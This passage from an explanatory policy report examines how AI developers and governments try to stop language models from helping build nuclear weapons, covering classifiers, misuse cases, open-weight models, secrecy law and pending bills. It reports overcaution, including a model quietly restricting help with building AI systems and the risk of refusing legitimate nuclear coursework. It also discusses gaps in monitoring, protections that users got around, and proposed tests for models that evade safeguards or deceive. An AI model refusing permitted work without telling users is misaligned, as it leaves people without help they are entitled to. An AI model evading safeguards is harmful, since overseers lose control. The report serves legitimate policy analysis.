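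Monitoring only part of the traffic makes a single concerning conversation less likely to be caught, but it has less effect on the chance of catching someone who has many such conversations over a long project. If Anthropic monitored a random 10% of conversations, a concerning one would have about a 9.5% chance of being flagged, while someone who held twenty would have about an 86% chance of being flagged at least once. This assumes that the classifier's errors are independent, which is optimistic because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other.

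Model protections have failed in practice. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, November 2026) reported that protections on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had not stopped federal investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks.

### Is there anything for the classifier to protect?

Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticised the NNSA's tests, thinks the classifier is irrelevant. According to the AI Now Institute, she calls it security theatre for Anthropic to promise that Claude won't help anybody build a nuclear weapon. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a classifier has none to block.

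The argument is weaker for non-experts, because a clear explanation of public material might help them. It also leaves out the classifier's value for detection. A flag can be useful even if every answer is worthless, because it shows that someone may be trying to build a weapon. Past groups have approached fraudsters, as well as scientists who might have reported them, and monitoring chatbots gives the authorities another chance to notice such groups.

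The classifier may also target a less important risk than it could. Anthropic built it to find conversations about developing nuclear weapons, and the published detection rate applies to those. The experts at the 2025 workshops worried more about people using AI to gather information on nuclear facilities, and Anthropic's figures don't measure how well the classifier would detect this use.

### Published cases of misuse

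Anthropic regularly reports on accounts it has closed. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The report has chapters on seven kinds of harm, including biological misuse and conventional weapons, but none on nuclear weapons.

That is weak evidence that nobody tried. The classifier may have missed the attempts, or Anthropic and the government may have preferred not to publicise them. The company also chose its cases because they were notable or new, so a beginner who lost his account after asking a few clumsy questions about plutonium would probably not appear in the report.

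The cases about conventional weapons are still relevant because they show what real weapons developers want from a language model. Anthropic describes six such operations, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group was working on guided rockets and missiles, and it used Claude in place of human software engineers. Claude's protections blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed.

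This is close to the practical help that past nuclear programmes seem to have lacked. It also somewhat supports Allison and Herzog's idea that models could take over some of the work of skilled staff, at least in software. But Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. The group also already had expertise and hardware, so the case fits the view that AI helps capable groups and offers little evidence about untrained individuals.

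Cases like this also lack a comparison group, so they cannot measure uplift. In one biological case, Anthropic estimated that Claude had mostly given clerical help, because its classifiers had limited the researcher to its weakest models. This is encouraging evidence for classifiers, but the company was assessing its own product.

The report also suggests that a search for real threats can turn up a lot of innocent work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though the search began with users the company had reason to suspect.

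Closing an account also has limits. In another biological case, the operator returned within days. A ban may permanently deter a curious beginner, but it seems more likely to inconvenience an organised group than to stop it.

### The cost to legitimate users

The harm from a false flag depends on what the developer does with it. If a second system reads the conversation and dismisses the flag, the user loses a little privacy without knowing it. If the classifier blocks the answer, a student may be unable to finish an assignment. Anthropic recognises this danger and gives nuclear engineering coursework as an example of something an overcautious system might refuse. It describes the nuclear classifier as a monitor and doesn't say whether a flag stops Claude from answering.

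Blocking would be hard to justify at a false-positive rate of 1%, because it would refuse about 10,000 innocent conversations to stop 95 concerning ones. Most of the mistaken refusals would probably affect people whose legitimate work comes closest to weapons, such as arms control researchers, historians and IAEA inspectors, some of whom help to prevent proliferation.

There are no public figures on how often the nuclear classifier inconveniences users, but Anthropic has had trouble with newer classifiers on other subjects. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported complaints about Claude Fable 5, which restricted help with developing advanced language models without telling users. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it adapted its classifiers to new threats.

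It is hard to decide whether to tell users when a filter has restricted an answer. If the refusal is visible, an honest user can complain or look elsewhere, rather than getting a worse answer without knowing why. But a dishonest user also learns that the developer has noticed something. For nuclear weapons, there is a case for monitoring quietly and answering normally unless the request is plainly dangerous, since most flags would be false alarms and a real one would be worth investigating.

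Axios notes that a developer can find it hard to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to learn how to build a bomb. In biology, Anthropic has concluded that a classifier cannot solve this problem alone, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons programme may send the same request. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic lists offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty programme alongside its real-time classifiers.

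The problem may be milder for nuclear weapons. Medical researchers can have legitimate reasons to study a dangerous virus, but there is no civilian reason to build a nuclear device. Still, engineers who make plutonium into reactor fuel would have good reasons to ask questions that might look alarming from anyone else. A trusted-user programme would suit these engineers fairly well because their employer could vouch for them, but it would suit students and independent researchers less well.

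### Adoption by other developers

A single company's filter is less effective if people can ask a competitor's model the same question. Anthropic has seen this happen in biology, where a service used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it would share its approach to the nuclear classifier with the Frontier Model Forum, and a company spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Five months later, the forum listed classifiers as a possible measure against nuclear risks and linked to Anthropic's work, but it did not name any developer that had adopted one.

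Adopting the classifier may well be technically easy, but a company would still have to test it on its own users' questions, which may differ from those people put to Claude, and pay someone to review the flags. If every company used the same classifier, they would all miss the same kinds of conversations. This would be less likely if companies built their own from the NNSA's indicators, though that would take more of the agency's time.

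### Open-weight models

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot filter the answers, monitor the conversations, close an account or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

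The gap varies with the date and the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months. In October 2026 it put the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Nobody has published an estimate for nuclear knowledge. Four months may be too short if the furniture result is a better guide to practical problems than a general index is.

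These models have also overtaken the early version of o3 behind deep research, for which OpenAI published nuclear results in February 2025. Epoch AI's index gives o3 a score of 147.3 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, 151.6. The margins of error overlap, and the index does not measure nuclear knowledge. But people can now download a model that is probably at least as capable in general as the one OpenAI judged unable to give meaningful help.

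Someone whom Claude refuses can turn to a downloaded model, so a filter on a closed model like Claude prevents only the extra help that the closed model would have given. In the invented example of the technical exercise, AI raised the success rate by 35 percentage points, of which this year's model accounted for only 5. If last year's model is open-weight, a perfect filter on this year's prevents only those 5. The delay is also short compared with the length of a weapons project. The Nth Country Experiment lasted three years and covered only the design.

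Filters may still be useful despite this. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, although Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the leading ones within a year. A lone beginner is also more likely to use a popular chatbot than to set up his own model, and classifiers are most likely to catch this kind of user. A state programme would probably prefer a private model anyway, if only to keep its questions secret. So filters on closed models are probably most effective against beginners, who are also the least able to build a weapon.

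### Removing material from training data

If developers left sensitive material out of the training data, the model would not learn it. This approach is attractive for open-weight models because it does not rely on a separate filter that users could switch off.

The Frontier Model Forum says that data filtering shows promise but that its effectiveness remains an open research question. The Forum cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute on using filtering to make protections in open-weight models harder to remove, but reports no tests of filtering on nuclear-related data.

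Filtering training data would face some of the same problems as the classifier, on a larger scale. Suppose 100 documents contain some sensitive fact, and a filter has a 95% chance of catching each one. About five would get through, and the chance of removing all 100 would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A model might not learn much from five documents, but its developer could not be sure without testing it. False positives would matter less than with a classifier because no user gets a refusal, but removing too much reactor physics would make the model less useful to nuclear engineers.

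Secrecy is a problem here too, because the NNSA could not identify the most sensitive public documents without confirming what they contain. General indicators like those used to build the classifier might avoid this.

More fundamentally, a capable model may not need the missing documents. Dobson and Selden started from published physics and worked out much of the rest. No developer would remove all of that physics, because reactors, medicine and much ordinary science depend on it. A model that can search the web can also look up what its developer left out of its training. Filtering therefore seems most useful for smaller models without web access, and less useful for the most capable ones.

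The Forum also suggests limiting how much sensitive information is public, which would reduce what models can learn and look up. Only governments and nuclear facility operators can do much to limit it, and doing so would have little effect on copies that people have already saved.

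## Nuclear secrecy law and AI law

AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to filter, but American law has made certain information about nuclear weapons secret since 1946, whoever produces it. The newer AI laws in California, New York and the European Union apply to large developers and mention nuclear weapons only briefly. They mostly require companies to explain how they manage risk.

### Restricted Data

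The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 law and is still in force. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category of that name covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the Act's term for plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information is exempt only if officials have declassified it. Read literally, this definition would include much of a nuclear engineering course, so the category is workable only because the government has declassified a great deal.

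Most secret information in the United States becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". According to the encyclopedia article *Born secret*, Howard Morland, a journalist who came into conflict with the rule, compared it to a permanent gag order on nuclear ideas.

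Published information also stays legally secret until officials remove it from the category. The U.S. Code even lets them return some weapon design information to the category after moving it into ordinary military secrecy.

Passing on Restricted Data is a crime if the person means to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and the maximum sentence is life in prison. If the person only has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do either, the maximum is ten years. The government can also ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the law.

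Officials have rarely used the doctrine against private work. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, once reported that the only privately generated information the government had classified under the Act was a method of enriching uranium. It corrected itself after the head of the Energy Department's classification office remembered at least one other case.

### What the Progressive case settled

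In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Morland about the hydrogen bomb. He had interviewed scientists and officials and used only public sources, but had combined them in a way few outsiders had managed. The magazine sent a draft to the Energy Department to check, and the government sued. According to Princeton CITP, the government accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger came from setting out certain concepts together for the first time. Judge Robert Warren, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction against publication.

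While an appeal was pending, a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the appeal court dismissed it as moot. The magazine published the article that November.

In *United States v. The Progressive*, a trial judge temporarily blocked the publication of material based on public sources. The decision does not bind other judges, and no higher court ruled on whether the Constitution allows the government to silence someone who never had access to secrets. The case also did not test the criminal provisions, because the government did not charge anyone. The injunction stopped one magazine, but other people could still work out and publish much the same information. Using injunctions against AI would face the same problem.

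### Who communicates what a model writes?

In the Princeton CITP article, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson write that if a model answered a question by combining public papers to produce Restricted Data, there is a high chance that the law would treat the answer as an unlawful communication. No court has considered this issue, and there is no public record of the Energy Department applying the Act to an AI model.

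A model is not a legal person, so someone else must have communicated the information. The developer is the obvious candidate, since it runs the system and sends the answer. But nobody at the company chose the words or even knew about the conversation, whereas the editors of *The Progressive* had read every line they meant to print. The user may also be liable, because the Act punishes people who acquire Restricted Data with intent to harm the country. The user's liability is fairly clear if they want to build a weapon, though such a person has already accepted the risk of much worse penalties.

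Intent is harder to establish for a company. Zhang and Henderson point out that Judge Warren more or less inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" from the danger of the information itself. They suggest that a court could do the same with a developer, especially one that had publicly warned about such risks, and quote an October 2024 warning by Anthropic as an example. Oddly, a company that warned the public would then be easier to prosecute than one that kept quiet.

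The comparison is weaker than it looks because the editors knew exactly what the government objected to. The Energy Department had told the magazine before the case came to court that the draft contained Restricted Data. An AI company that has received only a general warning that future models might be dangerous does not know that a particular answer contains secrets. Its position would change if government testers told it that its model was producing secrets and it kept the model on sale. That possibility could make a company less willing to have its models tested, unless the government promised not to use the results against it.

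Even a company that wants to comply cannot simply look up what is secret, because the detailed guidance is partly secret too. It can send a document it is unsure about to the Energy Department for review, as *The Progressive* did, but it cannot do this with millions of conversations. Testing its own models is also difficult, because an employee who gets a model to produce Restricted Data then has that data on an ordinary office computer. The company can instead refuse a wide range of questions, use general indicators like those the NNSA gave Anthropic, or let officials with security clearances do the testing.

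Zhang and Henderson suggest that if people can retrieve nuclear secrets from an open-weight model, its weights might be born secret. With a closed model that filters its answers, perhaps only the answers would be born secret. Everyone who had downloaded the open model would then hold Restricted Data, including people abroad whom American courts cannot reach. They want the government to tell developers in advance at what point a model's weights would become secret, since nobody can recall the weights after release.

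*Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats the Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research itself, though it says Congress must grant the authority.

It is settled that the category exists, that it can include private work, and that the government can go to court to protect it. Zhang and Henderson add that the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs. It is still an open question whether a model's answer counts as a communication, whether weights can be secret, and whether free speech protections cover either.

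### Nuclear help to other countries

The Energy Department also controls technical help that Americans give to nuclear programmes abroad, under a regulation called 10 CFR Part 810. The regulation covers help with reactors, enrichment and plutonium separation, including advice, training and equipment. A general authorisation allows help to many friendly countries, with reporting requirements. For other countries, an American company needs specific permission from the Secretary of Energy.

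A chatbot that advised an engineer in a foreign enrichment programme would be giving something like the assistance that Part 810 is meant to control. But the regulation exempts publicly available information and the results of fundamental research, which make up most of what a chatbot has learned. It was also written for exporters who know their customers. A chatbot's developer may not know who is asking or what country they are in, and someone using an open-weight model has no dealings with the developer.

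There is no public record of the department applying Part 810 to a model's answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* says that how export controls apply to such answers is largely unaddressed, because the debate has focused on chips and model weights.

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, partly in response to the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network. It requires every state to refrain from helping non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to make it a crime for them to try, and to control related materials, equipment and technology. A 2016 resolution called on states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology when carrying out these duties.

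The resolution's wording is broad enough for a government to cite when regulating AI models. But it binds governments, not companies, and lets each government choose its own laws. The Security Council committee that monitors the resolution collects reports and arranges help, but does not carry out inspections. As far as is publicly known, the committee has not told governments how to apply the resolution to language models.

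The United States has used export controls on AI models because of concerns about hacking. *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became a National Security Liability* (Lee, Ramsden and Loring, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the government pushed Anthropic to disable access to two of its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The Commerce Department then lifted the restrictions. The case suggests that officials could also act quickly against a model they thought was giving away nuclear secrets.

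Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* says that the US government has no specific authority to block a model's deployment and no concrete thresholds for doing so. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration on AI, calls the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The law firm Paul Weiss adds that the government acted against Anthropic's models after their release, and that acting this late will not always work, particularly with open models.

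### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model can contribute is by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A nuclear explosion in a city would meet these thresholds, so whether the definition applies would depend on how much the model helped.

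California's definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion serves as a legal baseline, like the one in an uplift test. It is fairly strict for companies, because they cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that last year's model would have given it too. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, can restrict information even when it is public.

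The act requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, but the developer does not need anyone's permission for the release. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear risk, so the framework has to address it in some way. In the document it wrote partly to satisfy this law, OpenAI explains that nuclear weapons work cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting. It is not publicly known whether California's Attorney General, who alone can enforce the act, considers that explanation enough. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect national security, so the public would probably never learn of a worrying nuclear result.

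Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but most of the definitions of an incident require actual harm. If a model gave someone excellent advice on building a weapon and the police arrested him before he harmed anyone, the company might not have to report it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, imposes higher penalties for repeat violations and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois has added SB 315.

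Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already give the federal government exclusive control over the risk from nuclear information, which would override state laws on the same subject. They made this argument about an earlier California bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties, but the governor vetoed it. The argument seems weaker against California's present act, because a duty to publish a risk framework doesn't determine what nuclear information anyone may share. The Supreme Court also left states some room in 1983, when it let California restrict new nuclear power plants for economic reasons even though safety was a federal matter.

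### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. Its preamble mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the ways a model could make it easier to develop a weapon.

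A Code of Practice sets out the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Signatories have to assess four risks for every such model, and nuclear weapons fall under one of them. They must also send a report to the European Commission's AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

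| | California | New York (from January 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| How nuclear risk enters | Expert-level help with a nuclear weapon, as part of "catastrophic risk" | Much the same as California | Part of one of the four risks in the Code |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models and incidents | The same, with most incidents reported within 72 hours | Test models, reduce risks, report to the AI Office |
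| Who checks | Attorney General; no compulsory outside audit | Attorney General and a new state office | AI Office, and usually outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission has been able to impose such fines only since August 2026.

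The AI Office has better legal tools than the American states, but it has no access to American nuclear secrets, so it can judge no better than a company whether an answer about weapons is correct. European AI law may also conflict with American secrecy law, because an American developer that gave European officials a detailed account of the nuclear weapons information its model could produce might be disclosing Restricted Data to foreigners. A careful lawyer would advise sending only a summary, which would leave the officials with little to check.

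### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though the President called it morally binding.

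None of the published commitments is specific to nuclear weapons. An outside auditor could ask a company why it had not tested its models for nuclear risk, which would be useful with a company such as xAI. But an auditor without a security clearance, like anyone else without one, could not see classified nuclear information.

### Bills that would give the Energy Department a role

Two bills would make the Energy Department test advanced models. The more relevant is U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, introduced on 27 July 2026. Its stated purpose is to have the NNSA set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program.

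Under the ATOMIC Act, the national laboratories would test whether AI models generate sensitive nuclear information, evade their protections or behave deceptively. The bill covers developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, and would require them to give the testers secure access and technical information (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). The department would report to Congress within a year and then annually for the programme's seven-year life.

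According to Deseret News (2026), the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes generating Restricted Data, and generating information or assistance likely to help someone unlawfully develop or acquire a nuclear weapon or nuclear material. This is wider than California's definition because the output counts even if nobody is hurt. It also covers useful help that isn't secret, and the people judging the output would be allowed to know the right answers.

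The bill would mainly produce information. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that it was "not putting guardrails on" AI, and that lawmakers would discuss those later. In response to concerns about smaller developers, he said that many of them train their models on the answers of larger ones, as he believes the Chinese company DeepSeek did, so testing the large models would in effect test the small ones. This is partly right, but a model trained this way may lack the original's protections, and its developer can add other training. The NNSA would have to test downloadable models directly to find out whether this has happened, which it can do without any company's permission.

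The other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is older and much tougher. It was introduced in the Senate in 2025 and would cover many dangers of advanced AI besides nuclear weapons. The text published by the U.S. Congress would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they take part in the Energy Department's programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* describes the bill's sponsors as a bipartisan pair of senators.

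The defence act for 2026, which Congress has already passed, limits the NNSA's spending on AI research to its nuclear security missions but allows wider AI programmes elsewhere in the Energy Department, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*. The ATOMIC Act's tests would presumably count as nuclear security, but the Senate bill's general programme would probably have to be run elsewhere in the department.

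Neither bill has become law. The ATOMIC Act went to the House Science, Space and Technology Committee in July (ExchangeMonitor, *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee*, 2026), and by early December there was no public sign of a vote. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. *Fuel, Financing, and Permits* (genathekernel, 2026) makes the same point about several energy bills.

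The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jacobs, Maloy and Representative Don Beyer have released an outline for another AI safety bill. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that includes a federal role in testing (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026). But a Republican president would still have to sign any bill, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the scope and timing of new laws as uncertain.

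Other proposals give nuclear risk less attention. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The original version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors, now wants to keep the stricter state laws and override only the weaker ones.

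Anthropic has drafted a federal AI bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, but only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. The article adds that no other federal agency could suspend a model. The list omits nuclear weapons, although Anthropic has worked more closely with the NNSA than any other developer is known to have done. If Congress passed this draft, lawyers might dispute whether the government could still use the Atomic Energy Act to stop a model that was revealing nuclear secrets.

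### Material, information and models

The three sorts of control reach different people:

| Control on | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Material: IAEA safeguards and physical protection | Anyone who needs plutonium that a state has already made, with or without AI | Governments that make their own in secret or hold uninspected stocks |
| Information: Restricted Data, Part 810 | People and companies under American jurisdiction | Foreign developers, users of declassified information, anyone who works out a secret and tells nobody |
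| Models: state and EU laws | Large developers that sell in those markets | Small developers, downloaded copies, a state's private models |

A lone non-expert faces secrecy law, controls on models and controls on nuclear material, but only the controls on material would stop him whichever model he used. A secret state programme can avoid most of the controls on models by running its own copy, and foreign secrecy law has little effect on it. A group with government backing might also get past the controls on material if its sponsor supplied the plutonium.

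### Is existing nuclear law enough?

People who think so can point first to the controls on fissile material, which do not depend on how capable a chatbot is. xAI relied on this reasoning when it decided not to run nuclear tests. Secrecy law adds a second barrier, since the most sensitive information should never enter a commercial model's training data. Heidy Khlaaf, discussing Anthropic's classifier, argued that a model never given nuclear secrets has none to reveal, which supports this view. If a model did work out something secret, the Atomic Energy Act already gives the government subpoenas, injunctions and criminal penalties, which are stronger tools than any in California's law.

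A new AI law could also do some harm. Each test and report on a model's nuclear knowledge creates a document that somebody could steal, so a law that required companies to collect dangerous answers to report them would be a mistake.

The Atomic Energy Act lets the government act against disclosures of nuclear secrets but does not require anyone to look for them. Officials can seek an injunction to stop a company from revealing secrets only if they know it is about to do so, and no American law currently requires a developer to let cleared experts test its model. The 2024 instruction that the Energy Department test frontier models has lapsed. The first sign of a problem could therefore be a conversation that a classifier happened to catch.

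Secrecy law also leaves out much of the help that might matter most to a beginner, such as clear explanation and practical troubleshooting. Some troubleshooting advice might be Restricted Data, but much of it would be ordinary engineering. California's definition could include such help because it depends on whether the assistance is expert-level, not whether it is secret, though the definition gives the state no means of checking.

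The case for relying on existing law is strongest for preventing an attack, since nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material. It is much weaker for finding out whether AI models are changing the risk. Requiring the largest developers to let cleared government staff test their models would fix most of that weakness and impose only a modest burden. The ATOMIC Act comes close to this, but for a foreign model that anyone can download, it would do little more than let the government find out how capable the model was.

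Zhang and Henderson take the Atomic Energy Act's power over AI more seriously than most people do, but they end up doubting that restricting information is the right tool. Morland and Phillips got into trouble for combining public facts long before AI could help. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people have models that can do the same, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps. For nuclear weapons, that mainly means guarding plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
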